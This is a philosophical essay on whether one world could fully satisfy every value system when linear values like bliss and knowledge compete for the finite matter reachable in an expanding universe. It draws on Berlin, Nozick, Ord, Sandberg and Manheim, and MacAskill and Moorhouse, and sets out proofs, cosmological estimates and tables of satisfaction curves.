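# Whether a Utopia for Everyone Is Possible When Values Compete for the Same Finite Matter

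## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A utopia, in ordinary speech, is a perfect or nearly perfect society. Thomas More coined the word in 1516 from Greek parts meaning "no place", and most utopias since then have been one person's picture of how everybody ought to live. But people disagree about what makes a world good, and the things they value, such as cathedrals, wilderness and large families, take up land and energy. Competition for these resources is a planning dispute within a town, but it becomes a philosophical question when it concerns all the matter humanity could ever reach, which is enormous but finite. The question is whether one world could be a utopia by everyone's standards if those standards require different uses of the same matter.

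Political philosophers asked a version of this question first. Isaiah Berlin, in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, called a perfect whole in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent". His examples were liberty against equality and justice against mercy, and he held to the same view in *A Philosophical Self-Portrait* (1996). More matter would not resolve these conflicts, since a judge who gives a thief the full sentence has not shown mercy. Robert Nozick started from the diversity of people rather than of values. He proposed a framework of many communities because, as Bader explains in *The framework for utopia*, no world is best for everyone, though one can be best for each of its own inhabitants.

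Philosophers who think about the very long-term future introduced the version about matter. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives the stars of our galactic neighbourhood could support and treated every unused star as a loss. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, asked how two ideologies with opposed aims might divide such a future between them. MacAskill (2025) gives the fullest recent treatment in *Better Futures*, a series of essays he wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse.

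### Two readings of "everyone"

"A utopia for everyone" could mean that every person has an excellent life. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe such a world, which they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live in it at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Earth is a natural paradise again, and anyone who wants to live elsewhere can.

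The phrase could also mean something quite different, that every value system gets the world it ranks highest. A woman living in common-sense utopia might believe that each additional happy life makes the world better. Her own life is excellent, but billions of galaxies are empty, so she concludes that the world has achieved only a tiny fraction of its potential value. Giving her a nicer house wouldn't help, because her complaint isn't about her own life.

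The two readings can also differ in the opposite way, when a world is ideal according to a moral theory but not for the people who existed beforehand. Suppose a theory counts only the total amount of pleasure, and some machine could produce more pleasure from a given amount of matter than a human being can. The best world according to that theory may then contain no human beings.

The essay *Why might the future be good?* similarly distinguishes two ways a good future might come about. In one, self-interested people bargain with each other and end up with a world that is good to live in. In the other, altruistic people use their influence to shape the world according to their values. The author expects self-interest to produce decent conditions for those who bargain, but doubts that it would lead them to create nearly as many new people as they could. So a future that succeeds on the person-by-person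 reading might still look like a very large failure to someone who judges it by the number of lives it contains.

Competition for matter is most intense if "everyone" is taken to mean every value system, and the word has that meaning from here on unless otherwise noted.

### Value systems, shares and satisfaction levels

A *value system* is any standard that ranks possible worlds as better or worse. A person or a religion can hold one, and a moral theory counts as one even if nobody fully lives by it. One person can also hold several. *Stratified Utopia* describes its author's desire for weekend parties and the admiration of friends alongside a desire to maximise total wellbeing, and notes that a world that really maximised total wellbeing would not contain those parties. The essay also uses "values" to cover decision procedures and views about how one's values ought to change, but the ranking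 is enough for a question about matter.

A value system's *share* is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of all usable matter and energy that goes to it. This matter and energy is in the affectable universe, the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever influence. By MacAskill's figures, the affectable universe has about 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars. A value system that received only the Milky Way would have a share of about one in 20 billion. If each piece of matter serves only one value system, the shares can't add up to more than 1.

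The *satisfaction level* is how well a value system does with what it has. Level 0 is getting no matter, and level 1 is the best it could do with all of it. Levels in between need a rule, because a ranking gives the order of worlds but not the distances between them. The usual rule compares worlds with gambles. If a value system ranks a world equal to a gamble with a 60% chance of all the matter and a 40% chance of none, that world has satisfaction level 0.6. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of futures this way, but they set 0 at human extinction and 1 at a future that humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well. They also grant that the method leaves out some moral views, because some views do not rank every pair of worlds.

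The number describes only one value system, by that system's own standards. If two value systems both stand at 0.5, that doesn't mean the world contains equal amounts of good from each, or that raising one to 0.6 matters as much as raising the other.

An outcome can also score below 0. Tomasik imagines a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would clear away most wild habitat to end that suffering. He scores each side 100 if it wins outright and 0 if it loses. On the scale used here, the welfarists' defeat would score below 0, because a forest full of animals in pain is worse by their standard than bare rock. The simple cases leave this out by assuming that what happens to the matter a value system doesn't get has no effect on its score.

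### Four ways value can respond to matter

Let *s* be a value system's share of the matter and *f(s)* the highest satisfaction level it can reach with that share. Every curve *f* starts at 0 and ends at 1. The prospects for sharing depend on the curve's shape between those points, and MacAskill and Moorhouse sort the possible shapes into four kinds.

When satisfaction grows **in proportion** to matter, *f(s) = s*, so half the matter brings half the satisfaction. *Why might the future be good?* endorses a value like this, on which a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. A value is *linear*, or *resource-hungry*, when each further unit of matter adds about as much as the last. The amount varies in practice, since a civilisation might get more or less out of its second planet than its first, but these differences average out at very large scales because the universe is much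 the same everywhere.

Satisfaction can grow **faster than in proportion** to the share of matter. In Tomasik's example, someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Then *f(s) = s²*, and half the matter brings only a quarter of the satisfaction. This person would turn down a guaranteed half of the universe for a coin flip over all of it, because the coin flip is worth 0.5 and the guarantee 0.25. Tomasik suspects such agents are rare, and MacAskill and Moorhouse find views of this shape very implausible.

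Value can grow **ever more slowly, without limit**, with each unit of matter adding less than the one before. For example, if value is logarithmic, so that *m* stars are worth log₁₀(1 + *m*), then going from no stars to nine adds almost exactly as much as going from a tenth of the universe's stars to all of them. Variety might be a real case, since Bostrom notes that a growing population may add to diversity at a declining rate.

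Value can **level off**, so that past some point more matter brings the value system almost nothing. *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of religious people who care about particular places, such as Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges. Adding a galaxy would not make the Ganges more sacred. A value is *satiable* if a limited amount of matter can satisfy it almost completely.

A value with a ceiling is satiable only if the ceiling comes early. If all the matter in reach would barely begin to approach the ceiling, the curve is close to a straight line over the whole range anybody could use, and the value is linear for practical purposes.

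The table below gives numbers for one curve of each kind, assuming a total of 10²² stars. The formulas are only illustrations. In the last row, the number 5 sets how early the curve flattens, so that the value system reaches 0.99 with a single star.

| Shape | Formula | One star | One galaxy in 20 billion | 1% of everything | Half of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | *s* | 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 | 0.50 |
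| Faster than in proportion | *s*² | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Ever more slowly, without limit | log₁₀(1 + *m*) ÷ 22 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Levelling off | 1 − e^(−5*m*) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The logarithm in the third row is a somewhat favorable example of its category. A square root also grows ever more slowly without limit, but a value system with *f(s) = √s* would get a level of about seven millionths from that one galaxy, while the logarithm gets more than half. "Diminishing returns" describes both functions, so the term is not very informative unless we specify how fast the returns diminish.

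### Bliss, knowledge and the people now alive

Three value systems will serve as the running example.

The *bliss value* ranks worlds by how much bliss they contain, no matter who feels it or where. It is linear, so if some arrangement of matter produces bliss as efficiently as physics allows, twice as many copies of it produce twice as much bliss.

The *knowledge value* ranks worlds by how much knowledge they contain. The example stipulates that it too is linear. One could easily argue for another shape, because a second copy of a proof adds nothing to what a civilisation knows, and the most important discoveries might come early and require few resources. Anyone with those doubts can read "knowledge" as a label for whatever the second value is about. The example needs two values that could each use any amount of matter, and for different things.

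Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of the essays in MacAskill's series, describes a similar disagreement between hedonists who care only about bliss and rival theorists who care mainly about wisdom. It also explains why such disagreements are easy to miss today. Goods such as health and wealth help with nearly any aim, so people with different ultimate values can support the same hospitals for a long time. They start to want different things once those shared improvements run out and technology lets each of them build exactly what they think is best.

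The *living-people value* ranks worlds by whether the people now alive have good lives, and gives no credit for creating new people. It is close to the first reading of "everyone", but covers only those who already exist. The example therefore treats concern for persons as one value system among others. Bostrom contrasts a view of this kind, which philosophers call "person-affecting", with the view that total wellbeing is what counts. He returned to it two decades later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), which weighs the timing of a new technology by what it would do for existing people. In some of the paper's models, the benefit to them grows more slowly as it gets larger.

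In the example, the living-people value counts as satiable, and satisfying it would take little matter. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom supposes that an average star could sustain about ten billion biological humans. Roughly eight billion are alive today, so on that figure one star out of 10²² would be enough.

Bostrom himself raised a serious doubt about this shape. In today's world, extra wealth soon stops making a person much better off; he observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But advanced technology might offer new things to buy, such as a vastly longer life or a vastly larger mind, and it isn't obvious that the returns on those fall off sharply. Forethought likewise finds nothing incoherent in wanting 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000. A value system that required the longest and grandest possible existence for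 each living person could therefore take as many resources to satisfy as the bliss value. The living-people value in the example requires only good lives, of the long, free and healthy kind that common-sense utopia describes, and once eight billion people have them, another galaxy adds almost nothing.

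## Why values that want all the matter cannot all be satisfied

Fully satisfying either the bliss value or the knowledge value would take every star in reach, and a star used for one can't be used for the other. So they can't both be fully satisfied, and this can be proved in a few lines.

### The proof

Take any number of linear value systems that divide the usable matter among them.

1. Each piece of matter goes to at most one value system, so the shares add up to at most 1.
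2. Each value system is linear, so its satisfaction level equals its share.
3. The satisfaction levels therefore add up to at most 1.
4. If one value system reaches level 1, no matter remains for the others, and they all stand at 0.

Suppose there are two value systems, bliss and knowledge. If bliss is satisfied to 0.7, knowledge can reach at most 0.3, and an even split of the matter puts both at 0.5. Once all the matter is in use, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

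If ten value systems split the matter evenly, each gets 0.1 of it, and no other division raises the average. If three get 0.3 each, the other seven have 0.1 to share. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least 50% of the value of the best feasible future, and "near-best" if it achieves at least 90%. At most two of the ten could regard the future as mostly great, and both could do so only if each got half the matter and the other eight got none. At most one could regard it as near-best.

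Part of this result holds without linearity. If each value system gains at least a little from every further unit of matter, it reaches level 1 only with all the matter, and two value systems can't both have all of it. But the shortfall may be too small to worry about. Two values that follow the logarithmic curve described earlier would each reach 0.99 with half the stars.

The proof has three premises, any of which could be false: the usable stock of matter is finite, each value system gains from every additional unit, and no unit fully serves two value systems. The conclusion that the levels add up to no more than 1 requires a stronger version of the second premise, that each unit adds about as much as the one before.

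### How much matter is within reach

Physics limits how far anything that leaves Earth can get. Space is expanding, and in the standard model of cosmology the expansion keeps accelerating because of dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills empty space at a constant density. Light that leaves Earth today will pass many galaxies, but it will never reach the more distant ones because the space ahead of it is expanding too fast.

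To find the limit, let *a(t)* be the size of space at time *t* relative to its size today. In a short time *dt* light covers a distance *c dt*, and dividing by *a(t)* converts this into today's distances. The greatest reachable distance is the sum of these steps from now to the end of time:

*R* = ∫ *c dt* / *a(t)*

Because *a(t)* will eventually grow exponentially, the later steps shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. Ord (2021) gives 16.5 billion light years in *The Edges of Our Universe*, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion. Cosmologists call the boundary at this distance the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of distant space, have already crossed it.

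Ord estimates the number of galaxies inside by multiplying the volume by an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies per cube a million light years on a side. This gives about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. He puts the number of stars between 10²¹ and 10²³, and MacAskill's figure of 10²² is in the middle of that range. *A Map of the Universe* uses the density of stars instead and gets 2 × 10²¹, which is also within Ord's range.

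These figures are for light, and spacecraft are slower. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how far a probe would get if it left at a given speed and then coasted, slowing relative to the galaxies around it as space expanded. They multiplied the volume within its reach by the density of bright galaxies to estimate how many it could reach.

| Speed at departure | Galaxies within reach | Estimate by |
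|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | about 20 billion | Ord |
| 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| 80% of light speed | 762 million | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | Armstrong and Sandberg |

Ord is more optimistic about slow travel. He imagines craft that stop at galaxies along the way and accelerate again, so at half the speed of light they would get half as far as light and reach an eighth of the volume. That would be around 2.5 billion galaxies, over twenty times the figure in the last row. Part of the gap arises because Armstrong and Sandberg's craft coast, and some of the rest is probably because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

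*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) puts the number of reachable stars lower, at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. It cites Armstrong and Sandberg, and assumes self-replicating probes that travel at a meaningful fraction of light speed and no rival civilisations. If every galaxy had as many stars as the Milky Way, Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts would imply 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ stars, so the lower range presumably assumes that most galaxies have far fewer stars than ours.

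It's also unclear how much of this matter anyone could use. By Ord's account, 98% of it is either dark matter or a very thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use dark matter. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7%. The usable amount is therefore uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The proof requires only that it be finite, which it is on all of these estimates.

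The weak point is dark energy, since we don't yet know whether it is weakening. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a three-year map of the sky from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument strengthened the case that it is, but that a 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards a constant density. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) reports further evidence from November that the universe isn't expanding as the standard model predicts, and Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) covers a 20-year galaxy survey whose final results don't quite fit that model either.

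Weaker dark energy wouldn't by itself make the stock of reachable matter infinite. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. Ord explains that for any *w* between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies are ever reachable. This limit would disappear only if *w* rose above −1/3 and stayed there. Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse, but then no matter could be used after the collapse.

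### From finite matter to finite value

Finite matter doesn't obviously imply finite value. An economy might keep finding better uses for the same atoms forever, or somebody might consider one thing infinitely valuable. In either case, the best outcome a value system could achieve with all the matter would have no definite value, so we couldn't measure the system's satisfaction against it. However, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that our decisions can create only a finite amount of value, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways.

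Sandberg and Manheim calculate that an economy growing by 2% a year for 100,000 years would end up 10⁸⁶⁰ times as large. In that time, nothing travelling at or below the speed of light could get far beyond the Milky Way, which has a mass of about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms. If all of that mass were as expensive as plutonium, growth over the period would average 0.075% a year. If it all became human beings who each produced a million dollars' worth of goods a year, the rate would be 0.08%. Even if each of those people produced an absurd 10¹⁰⁰ dollars' worth a year, the rate would be only 0.3%.

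These prices are unrealistically high, since plutonium would be worth far less if a whole galaxy were made of it. That strengthens the argument, because compound interest would exceed even this inflated value before long. The problem gets worse over longer periods, because the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any steady percentage growth eventually exceeds cubic growth.

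Sandberg and Manheim also consider value in a broader sense than economic output, as whatever guides a choice between possible states of the world. Physics limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold, and they put the limit for the reachable universe at 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits. There are therefore only finitely many states to choose between. If a value system ranks them, at least one state ranks highest, and it is only finitely many steps above the worst.

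Unlimited time would get around this if a civilisation could live and think forever, but thermodynamics seems to rule that out. Thinking involves correcting errors, which uses up energy, and a finite store of energy can't sustain this forever at a fixed temperature. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation could make a finite store last forever by hibernating for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled. This plan fails in a universe whose expansion is accelerating, because such a universe never cools below a certain temperature. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that eternal material life is implausible in any universe.

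Sandberg and Manheim answer many objections. The most obvious is that current physics may be wrong, as earlier physics was. They reply that new theories usually add to old ones instead of discarding them, and that relativity and quantum mechanics both tightened the limits on what can happen. They admit this doesn't refute the objection.

Another objection is that some goods might be infinitely better than others, so that no number of blueberries could make up for the loss of one banana. The reply is that a banana needs only a large finite value to be worth more than all the blueberries that could ever exist. The mass of the Milky Way would make only a few times 10⁴⁵ blueberries, so it is enough for a banana to be worth one more blueberry than that.

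Sandberg and Manheim show that value is finite if our physics is roughly right, but their argument deals less well with small probabilities. If there is any chance that physics allows infinite value, the expected value of the future is infinite. They try to exclude very small probabilities with the example of Robert, who gives up a certain dollar for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 100 billion dollars. No bank statement or newspaper report could convince Robert that he had won, because the evidence would be too weak to overcome such long odds. They conclude that probabilities this small shouldn't guide decisions. But the chance that our physics is wrong about infinity is far larger; a sensible person might put it at one in a thousand. The argument about Robert doesn't apply to a probability that large. They concede as much in their conclusion, where they compare the problem to Pascal's wager.

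### Whether every further unit adds value

Sandberg and Manheim point out that people prefer more to less only within limits, although economists often assume they always do. A person who likes blueberries doesn't want a planet's worth of them. The living-people value has a limit of this kind, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

Under a linear value, each additional unit of matter adds as much value as the last, provided that distant regions are as useful as near ones. Ord reports that cosmologists treat matter as roughly evenly spread at scales above about 300 million light years, so a civilisation's ten-billionth galaxy should be about as useful as its first.

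Satisfying a value can require all the matter even if none of it is used. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that, from some environmentalist perspectives, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible universe as an eternal nature preserve. Someone who thinks each untouched galaxy makes the world better competes with the bliss value just as directly as someone who wants to fill the galaxies with libraries.

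### Whether one unit can serve two values

The same matter can serve more than one value, as when a university both advances knowledge and makes its students happy. But such overlap shrinks once technology lets people with different values each build exactly what they think is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine "happiness machines" that experience bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone who cares about understanding and achievement might regard a future full of them as missing almost everything of value. The conflict would disappear only if the arrangement of atoms that yields the most bliss also yielded the most knowledge, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

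Sandberg and Manheim allow that the same atoms can take part in two or more valuable things. A single use of matter that serves two values, or a hybrid good, could raise the sum of the satisfaction levels above 1. But as long as no use is ideal for both values, they can't both reach level 1.

Taking turns doesn't help either. A star could power bliss for the first half of its life and research for the second, but it can burn its fuel only once, so this is another way of dividing the energy.

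### Why more matter or better technology doesn't help

The size of the universe has no effect on how fully a given share of it satisfies linear values. Sandberg and Manheim quote a remark in which MacAskill imagines one part of civilisation devoted to art and flourishing and large parts devoted to pure bliss, because "The universe is a big place." A division like that might still be a good compromise.

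Suppose we divide 10²² stars equally between bliss and knowledge. Each value gets 5 × 10²¹ stars and has a satisfaction level of 0.5. If the number of stars doubles, each gets 10²², but the most that could be achieved for either value with all the stars also doubles, so both stay at 0.5. Estimates of the number of reachable galaxies range from 116 million to 20 billion, but an even split between two linear values gives each half its potential whichever estimate is right.

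Technology works the same way, even when the improvement is enormous. Ord describes a possible example. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which falls with temperature. Space is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of around 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could in theory do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with it. Ord regards this as an upper bound, since the hardware might not work in such cold. If bliss and knowledge both depended on computing, waiting could multiply both by the same factor, but each would still have half of what it could have had with all the matter. An invention that reduced only the resources needed for bliss would produce more bliss in the bliss value's half and leave the knowledge value where it was.

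When the number of stars doubles, a compromise produces twice as much bliss, which should please an advocate of bliss in absolute terms. The scale hides this gain, so one could object that the advocate's unchanged satisfaction is an artefact of the scale. But the bliss lost by sharing also doubles. With 10²² stars, sharing meant losing the bliss that 5 × 10²¹ stars could have produced, and now it means losing twice that. For a linear value, the gains and losses from compromise grow at the same rate as the universe becomes richer.

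People with linear values all have an interest in enlarging the stock of matter, even if they disagree about how to divide it. They also have the same reasons to be patient. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach, only one part in five billion of the total. Ord calculates that waiting a year would make up for this loss if it improved what a civilisation achieved in each galaxy by the same proportion.

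### If the stock were infinite

If dark energy weakened past the threshold and the horizon disappeared, a civilisation could go on reaching new galaxies forever. Its stars could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, with the even-numbered stars going to the bliss value and the odd-numbered ones to the knowledge value. Each value would then have infinitely many stars. The even-numbered stars can even be paired off with all the stars, 2 with 1, 4 with 2, 6 with 3 and so on, with none left over, so in this sense the bliss value would have as many stars as there are in total.

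Ten value systems could do the same, and so could infinitely many. One takes the odd numbers, another the odd numbers times two, another the odd numbers times four, and so on without end. The proof fails at its first line because a fraction of an infinite total is undefined until someone specifies how to measure it.

Ord doubts this could happen in practice. Most matter will probably decay eventually, and later travellers would find only stray particles that take more energy to collect than they yield. A universe without travel limits would also have other civilisations expanding through it, and when they met, each would end up with a finite region. They could all have infinite shares only if they agreed on a numbering of the stars, which is hard in a universe with no centre and no signals faster than light.

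Even if these obstacles disappeared, it would be hard to say which of two infinite worlds is better. Suppose one world has bliss at every star and another has bliss only at every even-numbered star. The first is surely better, because some places in it are better and none are worse. But both contain an infinite amount of bliss, so a theory that simply adds it up implies that they are equally good.

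It also seems that the location of the bliss shouldn't matter. In the world with bliss at the even-numbered stars, we can move the bliss from star 2 to star 1, from star 4 to star 2, from star 6 to star 3, and so on. Now there is bliss at every star, but only its location has changed, so the two worlds must be equally good after all. Both principles are very hard to give up, and in a finite world they never conflict.

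The satisfaction scale also fails when bliss is infinite, because the scale depends on comparing gambles, and a 60% chance of infinite bliss has the same expected value as a 1% chance.

One way out is to use density, which is the limit of the fraction of matter inside a sphere that produces bliss as the sphere grows. If the even-numbered stars are spread evenly among the others, their density is one half. But densities are still shares of the matter. The densities of bliss and knowledge add up to at most 1, so the proof works as before. The method also has the ugly consequence that no finite change affects the density, so filling a billion empty galaxies with happy people would count for nothing.

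Some of this trouble might arise even if our reach is finite. An article in Nautilus treats an infinite universe as the reasonable default, since there is no evidence of an edge. If that is right, the total for a value that counts happiness everywhere is infinite whatever we do. Sandberg and Manheim reply that ethics is about decisions, and that any decision makes only a finite difference because it can't affect anything beyond our reach. This seems right for someone choosing what to do, though it less clearly satisfies someone who wants to know how good the world is. They also concede that their reply fails under some unorthodox decision theories, which allow a kind of influence on places no signal can reach.

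### Incompatible ideals without scarcity

Bliss and knowledge conflict only because they need the same matter. If each had its own universe, both would reach level 1. Berlin's ideals, such as justice and mercy, conflict because of their content, so more matter would not reconcile them.

In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin traces this thought to his reading of Machiavelli. Machiavelli admired the Roman republic and believed a state like it needed bold, proud citizens who could be ruthless when necessary. He also thought that people who practised Christian humility and forgiveness would never build one. Berlin was shocked to realise that both sets of virtues might be genuine and yet incompatible.

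Extra room helps somewhat with Berlin's conflicts, since the republic can have one planet and the monks another. That is enough for people who only want to live by their own ideal, but not for someone who admires both and wants a single society, or a single life, to have the virtues of each.

The satisfaction scale doesn't measure what that person loses. Level 1 is the best a value system could do with all the matter, so someone who values both justice and mercy reaches it once the world has the best possible balance of the two, no matter how much of each is lost. With bliss and knowledge, the loss described in the proof begins only when part of the matter goes to a second value system.

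## Full satisfaction and the best achievable world

A best achievable world can exist even though bliss and knowledge can't both reach level 1. Full satisfaction requires a world to reach a fixed level on every scale at once, while the best achievable world only has to be at least as good as any other the matter allows. Sandberg and Manheim's limit leaves only finitely many possible worlds, so any rule that ranks them all puts at least one at the top.

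There are many value systems, and they can rank worlds differently. One world ranks highest on bliss and another on knowledge, so "the best world" has no meaning until someone says how to combine the two rankings. Some worlds can be ruled out before then, because another world is at least as good under every value system.

### The Pareto frontier

Economists use a *production possibility frontier* to mark the limit of the combinations of goods that an economy can produce with its resources and technology. An economy below the frontier has spare capacity, and no economy can get above it. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, applies the idea to values. He stresses that feasibility depends on combinations, since two projects can each be affordable when both together are not, and limited resources can rule out a pair of values in the same way.

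The *Pareto frontier* is the set of possible divisions in which no value system can do better without another doing worse. On a graph with the satisfaction level of bliss on the horizontal axis and the satisfaction level of knowledge on the vertical axis, the frontier is a straight line from the bottom right corner, where all the matter goes to bliss, to the top left, where it all goes to knowledge. Points below the line waste matter. The top right corner, where both values are fully satisfied, is well beyond the line.

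Every division that uses all the matter is on the frontier, including the one that gives knowledge nothing. Choosing a point on the frontier therefore rules out leaving galaxies idle, but doesn't settle who should get them.

The frontier has a very different shape if we replace knowledge with a satiable value. Suppose this value reaches the level 1 − e^(−*s*/*c*) with a share *s* of the matter, where *c* is a small number that sets how early the curve flattens. If *c* is 0.001, a share on the order of a thousandth is enough to satisfy most of the value. At the bottom right corner, all the matter again goes to bliss. Moving just 0.7% of it to the satiable value lifts that value from 0 to 0.999, so the frontier rises almost vertically. It then turns sharply and runs nearly flat to the top left, because the satiable value has hardly anything more to gain. The bend is very close to the corner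 where both values are fully satisfied. For the living-people value, which needs about one star out of 10²², the gap between the bend and that corner would be far too small to draw.

The true frontier differs from the one people know about. Hamlin gives the example of spaceflight, which was physically possible in the early twentieth century but not with the knowledge of the time. Research can expand what a civilisation knows how to do, but it also uses resources that could have gone to something else. The frontiers described here are the true ones, and anyone who had to divide the universe would know them only roughly.

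### Nozick's framework for utopia

One response is to stop looking for a single best world, as Nozick does in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He grants that nobody can realise all social and political goods at once, then asks of the best of all possible worlds, "For whom?" The world you would most like to live in is probably not the one your neighbour would choose.

His answer begins with a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world, with any inhabitants, and live in it. But each inhabitant has the same power and can leave for a world of their own. Some worlds will empty out. For example, if you make yourself an absolute monarch, your subjects will move to a world identical to yours but without you. A world is *stable* if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. In a stable world, no group could do better by seceding.

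Nozick forbids people to design the inhabitants' preferences in their own favour. Otherwise, you could imagine subjects who want nothing more than to be your slaves. He also admits that he hasn't proved that stable worlds exist. If the benefits of a community grew with the square of its membership, for instance, people would keep leaving for larger ones forever.

In the real world, communities take the place of imagined worlds. Nozick gives a long list of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Yogi Berra and the Buddha, and finds it incredible that one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks utopia should instead be a framework in which people can found communities, try them out and leave. The framework is libertarian, but the communities don't have to be: a small communist community can require members to share for as long as they stay, and a different community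 can restrict which books circulate.

Nozick lists four ways in which reality falls short of the thought experiment: we can't create the neighbours we would like, communities get in each other's way, people can't easily find out about other communities or move to them, and some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He doesn't list a shortage of land or materials. In the thought experiment, each new world comes with its own space and resources, so creating one takes nothing from anybody else. Nozick carries some of this over to the real world when he says that anyone may start any sort of community compatible with the framework, because nobody has to join it. Being free not to join answers an objection to the community's rules, but it doesn't help someone who wanted the site.

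Elsewhere in the book, Nozick says a community that jointly owns its land may regulate what happens there, and in a footnote about private towns he requires that the founders acquired the land legitimately. But in the chapter on utopia he doesn't discuss what happens when the unclaimed land runs out. The blog A Thousand Nations (2009), in *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be*, is sympathetic to Nozick but concludes that a real framework would need easier exit and more places to go. It suggests floating settlements and charter cities.

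Space would provide far more than enough resources for people who only want to live in a certain way. With 20 billion galaxies in reach and about eight billion people alive, there are more than two galaxies for each person, and a monastery, for example, would need only a tiny fraction of one.

Bader shows that the framework can guarantee that everyone's preferences are fully satisfied only when those preferences concern their own community. It excludes preferences about how other people live, because satisfying one person's may rule out satisfying another's. A believer in the bliss value could therefore not want to leave her community and still object to the galaxies that produce knowledge.

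Nozick calls utopians who would force everyone into one pattern "imperialistic," and says they will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them. Believers in the bliss value don't fit this description very well. They may not want to coerce anyone and may be delighted to leave Earth alone. But they want every unclaimed galaxy, and a rule that lets anyone start a community anywhere gives them no reason to take only half.

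### Settling for nearly everything

Anyone whose value system got 99% of the most the universe could provide would have little reason to complain. So it makes sense to replace full satisfaction with a threshold *t* and ask when every value system can reach it.

A value system's *minimum share* for *t* is the smallest share with which it reaches that level. If each piece of matter serves only one value system, then all of them can reach *t* exactly when their minimum shares add up to at most 1, because there is then enough matter to give each one its minimum. Otherwise, at least one gets less than its minimum and falls short of *t*.

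A linear value needs at least a share *t* of the matter to reach satisfaction *t*. So, as shown earlier, only one linear value can reach 0.9, because two would need 1.8 times the available matter, and at most two can reach 0.5.

For the satiable curve we have to solve 1 − e^(−*s*/*c*) = *t*, which gives

*s* = *c* × ln(1 / (1 − *t*))

Bringing a satiable value to *t* = 0.9 takes about 2.3*c* of matter. Reaching 0.99 takes 4.6*c* and reaching 0.999 takes 6.9*c*, so each additional nine takes another 2.3*c*. If *c* is a thousandth of all matter, the value reaches 0.9 with 0.23% of the total. A linear value at 0.9 would use 90% of the matter, and the remaining 10% would be enough to bring 43 of these satiable values to 0.9.

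The table gives the minimum share needed to reach the threshold under several curves, and how many value systems with the same curve could reach it together. The logarithmic curve is the one used earlier, with a total of 10²² stars.

| Satisfaction from share *s* | Minimum share for 0.5 | How many fit | Minimum share for 0.9 | How many fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*² | 0.71 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| *s* | 0.50 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
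| √*s* | 0.25 | 4 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 10⁻¹¹ | 100 billion | 0.006 | 158 |
| 1 − e^(−*s*/0.001) | 0.0007 | 1,442 | 0.0023 | 434 |

The square-root curve has diminishing returns, but two value systems with this curve still can't both reach 0.9. The logarithmic value is much easier to satisfy than the satiable one at a threshold of 0.5 but somewhat harder at 0.9, so which values count as modest depends partly on the threshold.

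The table uses Moorhouse and MacAskill's thresholds for a "mostly-great" future (0.5) and a "near-best" future, or eutopia (0.9). They don't think the 0.5 threshold has any special importance, since going from 10% to 20% of the potential value is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%. A mostly-great future is at least as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction.

The "best feasible future" in this definition is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so only one future in ten thousand would be better. It can therefore fall below level 1 on the scale used here. Suppose bliss gets more than 60% of the matter in only one future out of ten thousand. Its best feasible future is then at level 0.6, and a future counts as mostly great for bliss if it reaches 0.3. If the same is true of knowledge and a third linear value, all three could have a mostly-great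 future at once. The amount of matter hasn't changed, but the bar is lower because the best outcome is so unlikely. Near-best would still require 0.54, which only one of the three could reach.

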